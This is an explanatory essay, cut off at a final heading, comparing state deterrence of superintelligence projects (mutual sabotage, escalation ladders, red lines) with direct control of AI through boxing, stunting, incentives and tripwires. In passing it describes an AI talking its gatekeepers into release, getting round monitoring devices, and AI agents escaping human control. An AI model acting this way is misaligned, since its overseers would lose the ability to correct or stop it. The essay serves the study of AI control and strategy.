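# Deterring a Bid for Superintelligent Dominance, Compared with Controlling the System Directly

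## What does it mean to deter a superintelligence project instead of controlling the system?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, though several of the world's richest companies are trying to, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could control one. Much of AI safety research looks for ways to control the system directly and make it safe to run, by shaping its goals, limiting what it can do and overseeing it. Another proposal applies deterrence, which states have long practised with nuclear weapons, to the people, firms and states that might build superintelligence. Its supporters would watch for steps towards superintelligence and attach severe consequences to them.

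### Two dangers from the same project

Deterrence makes sense only if a superintelligence project threatens people outside it. The usual argument that it does starts with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist its holder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow "complete world domination". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls much the same thing a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser "subnuclear dominance", under which a state could subdue its opponents in most respects but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would remove that fear too, for instance through AI that finds every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence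 that stops any retaliation.

Bostrom's explanation of how one project could get so far ahead depends on what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do. Suppose that a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. A six-month lead would not be unusual. Bostrom counts gaps of between one and sixty months for six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the fission bomb and the first satellites.

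The figures of nine and three months are only illustrative, and the argument is weaker if they are far from accurate. Bostrom does not rule out a slow transition, over years or decades, in which several projects advance side by side and none gets far enough ahead to dominate, which would leave a deterrent with less to prevent.

Besides dominance, another danger is loss of control, when humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given lower and varying estimates. He said he would tell governments to take into account a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put his own estimate of the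 threat above 50%.

Nobody can check such numbers, and a rival government need not accept any of them to feel threatened. As Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a foreign project endangers other states whether its owners lose control of a powerful AI or keep it. Owners who kept control could impose their terms on everyone else, and AI surveillance might make their rule impossible to overthrow. Direct control addresses only the danger of losing control, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would be an ideal tool for dominating other states.

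### Methods of direct control

Bostrom describes control as a principal–agent problem. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains the term with the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses. The hired person wants the fee and knows better than the buyer how many houses he has really seen, so he may do less than the buyer would like. A superintelligence project has two such problems. The sponsors have to get the engineers to do as they wish, which is a familiar difficulty, and the engineers have to get the AI to do as they wish. Direct control addresses the second problem. Deterrence brings in outsiders who have no control over the AI and may never see it. They can only change what the sponsors and engineers expect to happen to them if they continue.

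Bostrom divides methods of control into motivation selection, which gives the AI goals that fit human interests, and capability control, which limits what it can do. His forms of capability control are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Boxing cuts the system off from the world, either with physical barriers or by restricting it to a narrow channel such as yes-or-no answers. But a useful AI has to tell people something, and it may talk its human gatekeepers into letting it out. Stunting means giving the AI slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Too much stunting reduces it to ordinary software, but an AI that is stunted too little may work out how to make itself more intelligent.

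Incentive methods come closest to deterrence, because they work through what the AI expects. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI values only tokens, which are secret number sequences that its operators hand over one at a time as long as it cooperates. The first token carries 99% of all the utility the AI can ever obtain, the next carries 99% of what remains, and so on, so long schemes are worth very little to it. Bostrom reckons that the AI will always cooperate if rebellion brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation brings a risk below 1%. This works if losing one token means getting no more, because cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801 of the maximum, and rebellion is worth at most 0.98. The margin is thin, and the AI also has to trust its operators to hand over the tokens.

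He also considers whether society at large could supply the rewards and penalties, as the law restrains a rich foundation regardless of what its directors want. He answers that legal and economic sanctions depend on a balance of power, so they cannot restrain an agent that already has a decisive strategic advantage. The same must hold for a government or company that controls such an agent. A threat therefore has to deter the project before then, while the people who make it can still carry it out.

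### The word "tripwire"

A tripwire, in Bostrom's sense, is a mechanism that "performs diagnostic tests on the system (possibly without its knowledge)" and shuts the system down if it detects signs of dangerous activity. Programmers then study the recordings and decide whether to repair the AI or abandon the project. Some tests monitor behaviour. For example, a fake internet socket can trigger a shutdown if the AI tries to use it, which a properly designed AI would not do. Others measure ability and pause a system whose skills improve faster than expected. Others examine the AI's internal processing, perhaps for a change in how it represents its final goals. Bostrom thought tripwires were important during development but doubted that they could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any device humans designed. Danaher reports that Bostrom also worried that developers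 would lose patience with a mechanism that kept stopping their work.

This is still the common meaning in AI safety. LessWrong's *Tripwire*, a reference entry on a discussion site where many researchers in the field write, defines the word as a mechanism for detecting misalignment and shutting the AI down automatically. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) applies it to an AI whose goal is to switch itself off. If such a system gets past the barriers around its off-button, its developers learn that it has dangerous capabilities. The word has also gained a meaning in company policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, uses "tripwire" for a level of capability in an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take stated precautions once a model can do something dangerous. It suggests pairing each tripwire with a very hard test, such as whether the model can guide an amateur through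 a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these commitments.

In deterrence, a tripwire is a threat against anyone who takes a particular path to power. It consists of a red line (the step that a deterring party says nobody must take), a way to detect when someone crosses it, and a response decided in advance. Its targets must know about it, because its purpose is to make them stop before the line. Bostrom's tripwires, by contrast, can work on an AI that knows nothing about them, which he says distinguishes them from incentives.

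Deterrence is also meant to affect other developers' projects, whereas controlling one AI does nothing about the others. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on Bostrom's book, wrote in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that an unconstrained AI may overtake the constrained one as soon as another developer is less careful. She allowed that this might be too pessimistic, because a constrained AI could help its makers reach a more stable situation. Grace also quoted two writers who doubted that control is so hard. Brian Clegg thought the book gave too little attention to cutting the power supply, and Kevin Kelly saw control as an engineering problem, since people will reprogram AIs that make decisions they dislike. If they are right, deterrence is needed mainly to prevent a bid for dominance.

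### What a working deterrent needs

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI researcher David Abecassis draws on the work of the strategist Michael Mazarr to explain deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed standoff in which states expect rivals to disable any AI project that bids for dominance or risks loss of control. He describes deterring an action as making it less attractive by attaching penalties to it. The deterrer announces a red line and threatens a response, and the deterred party weighs that response against what it hopes to gain.

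His example is the American effort to keep China from attacking Taiwan. The United States, often with allies, is the deterrer, China is the deterred party, and the unwanted action is a large-scale military attack on the island. The United States has a policy of "strategic ambiguity" about what it would do, but the start of such an attack is the implicit red line. The threat is possible military intervention and severe economic damage.

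Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, arming Taiwan's own forces lowers the chance that an invasion would succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond failure itself. The standard example is economic sanctions, which are meant to leave China worse off even if its troops took the island. A single policy can combine both, as American policy on Taiwan does.

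Either kind of deterrence needs a credible threat. Abecassis divides credibility into capability, the technical means to carry out the threat, and will, the resolve to do so even though the response will also hurt the deterrer. The deterred party has to believe in both, so a navy that could defeat an invasion of Taiwan deters little if Beijing doubts that an American president would risk a war. The deterred party must also judge that the threatened losses outweigh the prize, which requires that it weigh losses and gains at all. Abecassis does not ask for perfect rationality, and he wants such analyses to pay more attention than they usually do to Chinese differences in perception, values and tolerance of risk.

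From these elements he draws up seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible.
5. The deterrer's will is credible.
6. The potency of the threat exceeds the net gains that the deterred party could expect.
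7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

The familiar case of Taiwan meets some of these conditions much better than others. An invasion force is hard to hide, which helps with condition 2. Condition 1 is harder to meet, because China could pursue the same goal in steps too small to justify a response, a method strategists call salami slicing. Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another. For example, even the most frightening threat achieves little if the deterrer cannot tell when to carry it out.

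### From a single dominant power to a standoff

Bostrom's book had already raised the possibility that outsiders might stop a superintelligence project by force. He was discussing the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which a project with a decisive strategic advantage might create. His rough precedent was the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike to preserve that monopoly. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have taken charge of uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would have given up their veto over penalties for cheating. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet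 Union.

The United States never turned its nuclear monopoly into permanent rule, but Bostrom doubted that this restraint would carry over to superintelligence. Conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably destructive, whereas a state with enough technological superiority might disarm every other state without killing anyone. He expected governments to see the danger and act on it. He wrote that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire by espionage, bribery, threats or conquest, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

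Bostrom presented this as a forecast, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed something like it as policy in a 2023 article for TIME. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and for governments to track every sale of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he wrote, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. When critics read this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, he replied that he meant destroying the datacentre, even in the face of nuclear threats. Abecassis points out that the plan assumes other states can detect when AI progress reaches a certain level, and that stopping it there prevents anyone from building smarter-than-human systems.

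In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues kept the threat of force but dropped the voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification (agreed ways to check that a party keeps to its declared limits) each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also oppose an open race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but they argue that China could watch such a facility by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

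The reasoning changed more than the policy did. Yudkowsky had asked governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from those interests and expect rivals to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects to protect their own survival, with or without a treaty. Abecassis wrote his checklist in April 2025 to test this proposal. He agreed that states cannot be expected to do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence, but he doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined rival.

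## How is the threat of mutual sabotage supposed to prevent dominance?

Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no major power would let a rival finish a superintelligence on its own, that each has the means to interfere, and that a government that understands this will hold back. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

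### From fear to restraint

Suppose China is behind the United States in AI and its intelligence services learn that an American project is close to superintelligence. China would have reason to stop the project whether or not the Americans could control the system, and American promises would not change that. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same point about Russia in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that it would not be reassured by a promise that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

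The worried state must also be able to sabotage its rival's project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think any major power could. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs to stay ahead.

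If the leading state expects rivals to disable its project before completion, it has little to gain from starting it. This is mainly deterrence by denial, because the leader expects to lose the project itself, although the more violent responses would also punish the state.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, restate the argument as a pair of preferences. China must prefer a risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer giving up some AI development to a war with China. If China's leaders would rather live under American domination than risk a nuclear exchange, their threat is empty. If an American president would rather fight than slow down, Washington may believe the threat and carry on anyway. Where both preferences hold, the two states settle for constrained development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accordingly treats MAIM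 as an alternative to a race, because each side slows its own work as well as its rival's. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks.)

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of increasingly severe steps. The first step is espionage, which damages nothing but lets a state learn what its rivals are building and how far they have got. The second is covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project while leaving its owners unsure whether the cause is an attack or a technical fault. The third is an overt cyberattack, which gives up that secrecy for a larger effect. The fourth is physical strikes on datacentres, which they think states would probably not need. The last is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens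 things unrelated to AI.

The order matters because a state that starts with the lower steps can still stop without having begun a war. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these steps as a way to express growing discomfort and show a willingness to go further. If the rival ignores them and fortifies its project, other governments learn something about its intentions before they have to decide whether to strike.

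Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has since put the same options in much the same order in a report on AGI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers what the United States should do if China develops AGI first. He begins with infiltration and cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. These attacks would come after China had the system, whereas under MAIM a rival would act while the project was still incomplete.

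### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Vulnerability alone does not make a standoff stable, because a frightened government may strike too early, hit a harmless target or mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose measures that states could take in advance, some alone and some by agreement.

Under the proposal, the escalation ladder should be clear to everyone. Nuclear rivals worked out the steps between a crisis and a launch so that neither side would misread the other, and AI powers could do the same. If Washington and Beijing both know that a cyberattack on a dangerous training project is a response to that project, the victim has less reason to see it as the start of a general war. Each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, which means that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

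Another measure is to build large datacentres in remote places. The superpowers put missile silos far from their big cities, and later in the Cold War strategists favoured "city avoidance", which meant targeting military bases rather than the population. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks argues for separating datacentres' power supplies from those of cities, so that an attack on a datacentre's electricity does less harm to residents.

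One measure, which may seem strange to a company's security staff, is a promise not to fortify datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the idea from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A superpower with a good missile shield could attack first and then intercept whatever remained of its victim's retaliation, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their shields and stay vulnerable. Similarly, a state that buries its datacentres takes away its rivals' ability to stop it, and they may decide to attack before construction is finished. Even a rumour of such construction could alarm them.

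*Against racing to AGI* supports this reasoning by considering the opposite case, in which AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Rivals would then have no threat milder than missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

However, a company cannot easily stay open to a superpower's spies while keeping everyone else's out. Under the same strategy, firms must keep their models away from criminals and terrorists, and a good defence against thieves also hinders intelligence services. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make companies lose much of their foreign talent and be destabilizing. He may be right that such security is out of reach for now, and if so, companies will remain vulnerable without a treaty. A treaty becomes necessary once such security is feasible, but the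 leading country would then have to give up something valuable. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew from it.

Attackers also need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, so that they don't disable a datacentre that only runs public chatbots. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can use the threat of sabotage to demand openness, including inspections, because a government can protect its work from attack by showing that it is harmless. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. Telling dangerous projects from harmless ones is harder with AI than it was with missiles, because the same datacentre can serve customers and design new models. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that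 arms control based on counting and capping weapons does not fit a general-purpose capability such as AI (NIPP, 2026).

Joint off-switches would go further, because a government worried about another state's project could halt it without attacking anyone. But the leading state would have to give its rivals a veto over its most valuable technology, and that would require much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

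Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these measures would improve the odds but doubts that states would keep to them. In his blog review *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he writes that the rewards for secretly breaking such a deal are immense, and that some governments have a history of doing the opposite of what it requires by hiding and fortifying their programmes and placing military targets among civilians.

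### Nonproliferation, competition and the end of the standoff

MAIM can restrain only actors that weigh consequences and are few enough to watch. For other actors, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation. They propose treating AI chips somewhat like fissile material, with export controls, tracking and action against smugglers. They also want developers to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and to build in safeguards that refuse help with weapons. Superpowers share an interest in nonproliferation. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses matters more to a terrorist group than to a state with nuclear weapons, and he compared the situation to the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival powers joined for similar reasons.

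Competitiveness is the remaining part of the strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, secure its supply of drones and admit more foreign AI scientists. In the interview, Hendrycks assumes that companies will go as fast as they can, and he hopes to turn the rivalry between states towards robots, chips and drones, where a lead would not threaten anyone's survival. Domestic chip factories would also partly protect the United States if a war cut off supplies from Taiwan.

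These policies sometimes conflict with MAIM. Deterrence requires each side to be vulnerable, but a competitive state tries to reduce its own vulnerability. Export controls on chips may slow a rival's project, but they also give the rival a reason to think the other side wants a monopoly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend the standoff to be temporary. In their conclusion, AI short of superintelligence spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, leaders see more to lose from conflict, and relations between the great powers ease. States could then develop superintelligence together through an intelligence recursion. It would go slowly, under the supervision of several governments, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of holding off dangerous development for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence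 they can verify.

Sabotage alone cannot bring about this ending. Growing wealth has not always made rivals friendlier. A supervised recursion would still need a reliable method of controlling what it produced, so the delay makes superintelligence safer only if researchers use the time to find one.

### Would a lead bring dominance?

All of this assumes that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. If superintelligence brought only a stronger economy or a better army, few governments would risk a war to stop a rival from building it.

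Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the advantage would come more from speed than from any single weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and deploy one new weapon after another before its rivals had countered the first. They suggest these could include missile defences, new kinds of drones and devastating cyberweapons.

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons for doubt. First, capabilities may not jump suddenly, as Bostrom also allowed. In 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States and thought progress was coming at a "digestible pace". Second, rivals might steal the leader's model, since its weights are files that a spy can copy. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely do this if it wanted to. Third, nuclear states could protect their arsenals well enough to strike back, even against an opponent with far better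 AI.

In assessments from 2026, the United States is still ahead. NIPP judged in July that China was behind in several critical areas, especially foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products) and advanced AI hardware. It concluded that China gains when everyone else slows down. In September the Bloomberg columnist Kluth wrote in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Donald Trump believes the United States is ahead "by a nose", and that Beijing cannot ease off while it is slightly behind. These are judgements about who is winning, and a small gap between models may correspond to a larger or smaller gap in power.

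Defenders of MAIM answer with a version of Bostrom's argument that a short gap in time can become a large gap in capability. They expect this to happen through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues rough numbers. A company such as OpenAI might have had 200 or so researchers. Once it has an AI that does research as well as they do, it can run 100,000 copies around the clock, each at perhaps a hundred times human speed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has imagined a decade's research in a year, or in a month. At ten years of progress per year, a six-month lead equals five years of research at the old pace, and at ten years per month it equals sixty. The rival might start its own recursion six months later and make the same progress, but the leader would already have had six months to use its greater capability.

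Stealing the model helps the follower less in this case. A stolen copy closes the gap at first, but the gap reopens if the leader's systems are still improving themselves faster than the thief can improve the copy. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested counting theft as a maiming attack because it also reduces the leader's relative advantage.

Nobody has observed a full recursion, so its speed is a forecast, though prominent researchers take it seriously. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. But 100,000 artificial researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, and Hendrycks's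 numbers do not show how much that would slow them.

A state with even a very large lead in AI would still have to turn it into power in the world. Stokes's CNAS report (2026) argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply the system to specific tasks at lower cost than by other means, and this would sometimes fail. A superintelligence might design an excellent missile interceptor in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build and test thousands of them, probably in view of foreign satellites. The argument from recursion answers the objection that China is only months behind, but it is a much weaker answer to this objection because it concerns research, not factories or armies.

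Deterrence depends more on what governments believe about dominance than on what is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a security risk in itself. A government could start a war over a lead that would never have brought dominance. Conversely, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state would have to be very confident of the danger before attacking a nuclear power, and a government that is only half persuaded may wait until it is too late.

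### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Most readers first encounter MAIM through a comparison with MAD, and much of the criticism is about how similar the two are. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They find four of these missing in AI and three uncertain.

| What made nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI |
|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of a weapon | Missing. Progress is gradual, which invites salami slicing. |
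| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing. Developers might hide or disperse their computing, and outsiders may misjudge even a visible project. |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing. AI could imitate another state's methods. |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain. Nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks could disable. |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain. Owners can rebuild datacentres or move the training elsewhere. |
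| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Uncertain. AI agents might escape human control. |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far. States do not yet act on MAIM's principles. |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this list applies the wrong theory to MAIM. MAD works through retaliation. A state that suffers a nuclear attack hits back, so it has to know who attacked and still have weapons to fire. Under MAIM, a state acts first to stop a project that it sees as an imminent threat. They call this preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The sabotaging state does not need forces that can survive an attack, because it has not been attacked. Its victim does not need to know who was responsible, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start the project, whoever the saboteur would be.

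The two entries about attribution and surviving forces therefore don't apply, since they seem to be about states attacking each other with AI. The difference also changes how loss of control affects the comparison. An AI that might escape its makers makes a project more dangerous, just as a nuclear weapon that might launch itself would make MAD more dangerous. But the risk of escape also gives other states, including allies, another reason to stop the project, which strengthens the threat behind MAIM.

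Four of the problems remain: a preempting state still has to know what it is preempting, see it in time, succeed in stopping it, and have persuaded its rival of all this beforehand. Preemption makes some of these problems worse. In a nuclear crisis, a state responds to a launch, which is hard to mistake and which the attacker has to begin. Under MAIM, the deterring state has to act first, based on an estimate about someone else's research, and if the estimate is wrong, it has attacked a peaceful project.

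Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution also fits badly with the wish for a clear escalation ladder. They say that a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line, but it learns very little from an act that nobody can trace or even recognise as sabotage. Covert sabotage may delay a project, and the general risk of it may discourage investment, but a government that wants to send a message has to let the other side know who sent it.

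They make a stronger case when they object to judging MAIM against an idealised version of MAD. Nuclear deterrence has worked even though its assumptions (rational leaders, secure forces) were often in doubt, and they ask less of MAIM, which only has to last until states arrange something better. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he uses the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD. He had in mind a wider range of standoffs. For example, he believes China doesn't shut down the American power grid because the United States could do the same in return.

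Kluth prefers a different Cold War model, the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both die if neither does. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that a nuclear power cannot credibly threaten to destroy itself on purpose, but it can take steps that raise the risk of a disaster nobody chose. A maiming attack on a nuclear-armed state would raise that risk. The conflict might end with a damaged datacentre, or it might escalate, and part of the attack's deterrent effect would come from that uncertainty.

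### Does MAIM already exist, and should states uphold it?

The debate about MAIM often mixes description with recommendation. Mowshowitz separates the claim that some form of MAIM is the default from the claim that states would be wise to pursue a better form of it. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper is unclear about which claim it makes.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have made claims of different strength about whether MAIM describes the present situation. In their paper, they wrote that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing AI superpowers. That same week, in a Time article for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the world "may soon enter" such a dynamic and that they expected it to become the default. Two weeks later, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later,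 not claiming that China thought this way at the time.

The strong claim combines vulnerability and deterrence, and the first can exist without the second. The United States and China may well be able to damage each other's AI projects, but this deters them only if their leaders change their plans because of it. Mowshowitz argues that for this to happen, everyone must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one other major power does too, that this power would escalate to stop them, and that the escalation would either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that states would meet these conditions in time. He notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons on the correct bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it, and that a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence.

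Governments' behaviour in 2026 does not look like deterrence either. Kluth quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and describes both superpowers as rushing forward because neither can trust the other to slow down. A leader who expected sabotage as his country neared superintelligence would have less reason to talk like that. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the world regarded training an AI as normal and firing missiles at datacentres as unacceptable. Those norms may be changing. TechRadar has since reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon Web Services datacentres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. Iran was not trying to prevent superintelligence, but the attack makes a strike on a datacentre easier to imagine.

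A model by Philip Root of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, supports part of the prediction. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The two states end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to be enough, so that states rarely have to carry it out. A single round cannot show this, because a threat depends on what a player will do next. Players who meet repeatedly can reach a stable arrangement, as Kluth notes, but only if they survive the early rounds.

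The recommendation could be sound even if the description is premature. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks on AI projects. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence whatever anyone recommends, and that without agreed steps, openness and remote datacentres, states will act in a panic and on poor information. Hendrycks and Khoja develop this argument. They accept many of the dangers that critics describe, but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM.

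Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead fortify its datacentres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacks the datacentres. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines, and it would keep open the possibility of an American victory. To uphold MAIM, the United States would have to accept the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. An American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat would also look weak at home. But China would see an American refusal to negotiate as confirmation of its fears.

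Other strategists reject both the race and the threat of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for the effects of advanced AI by strengthening its own systems and its defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. The disagreement is about whether governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even without a public doctrine. If they would, rules for sabotage could prevent some wars. But if most governments are not yet thinking about sabotage, a public doctrine may lead them to consider it, and give each of them a reason to hide its datacentres before the others find them.

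## Which step towards superintelligence should set off a response?

A government that threatens sabotage has to decide which act would make it carry out the threat. The choice is difficult because superintelligence would come after a long series of steps, nearly all of which also serve ordinary purposes. Manufacturers make AI chips, operators install them in datacentres, developers use them to train models, the models turn out to have new abilities, and at some point AI systems may take over the research. The government could draw its red line at any of these steps.

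Drawing the line at an early step towards superintelligence leaves plenty of time to respond, but it forbids a lot of harmless work. If the line is near the last step, it allows almost everything people want, but the response may come too late. Wherever it is drawn, the line has to be clear enough for both sides to agree on whether someone has crossed it.

### Five places to draw the line

| Red line | How early it falls | How sharp it is | Harmless activity it would forbid |
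|---|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced chips | Probably years before a dangerous system | Sharp, because few companies can make them | Chips for science, medicine and ordinary business |
| Concentration of computing power | Months to years before | Fairly sharp, once both sides agree on a number | Large cloud services and public chatbots |
| Size of a training run | While developers are building the system | Sharp on paper, but developers can divide or disguise the work | Training of large commercial models |
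| Dangerous capabilities | Late in training or afterwards | Blurred, because it depends on tests | Programming assistants and some medical research |
| Intelligence recursion | Perhaps the last step before superintelligence | Sharp in definition, blurred in practice | Little, except highly automated software development |

Inspectors can count chips, unlike algorithms or ideas, because chips are physical objects. Chips also matter a great deal to performance, and Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. But they propose chip controls as part of nonproliferation and do not make chip production a red line between the superpowers.

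A ban on new chips would leave the existing ones in place, and developers keep finding ways to do more with them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, after two years without new hardware, developers could do what would have taken nine times as many chips at the start. A limit on chips or datacentres would therefore weaken every year unless governments kept lowering it.

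The erosion may be slower than this suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has helped mostly at large scales. In an extreme version of that finding, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough computing power, and capabilities level off once the hardware stops growing. A freeze on hardware would then be a much stronger barrier.

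A limit on the computing power used in a training run is appealing because it is a single number, but developers would soon pass it. The computing power in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to another estimate in the same paper. If that continues, a limit a hundred times higher than today's largest run would last about three years. The limit would also leave out most of the research. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A state could stay under the limit while automating its experiments, which are the part of the work a recursion would speed up.

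A red line at dangerous capabilities is closer to what governments fear. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. But the paper's main text, published in 2025, reports that some leading models without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks. In April of that year, Abecassis could see no threats or sabotage against AI progress beyond export controls. If expert-level virology was a red line, developers had arguably reached it, and rival states had not stopped them.

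All five lines also share a difficulty, because the danger of dominance depends more on the gap between rivals than on how capable any one of them is. Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, makes this point in a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where he writes that China is unlikely to lose its power if its systems always remain nearly as good as American ones. Two states that crossed a capability line in the same month might alarm each other less than a state approaching it alone would alarm its rivals. The gap matters only for the danger of dominance, since a system that escaped its makers would threaten everyone however close the race was.

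### The recursion line and the value of a month

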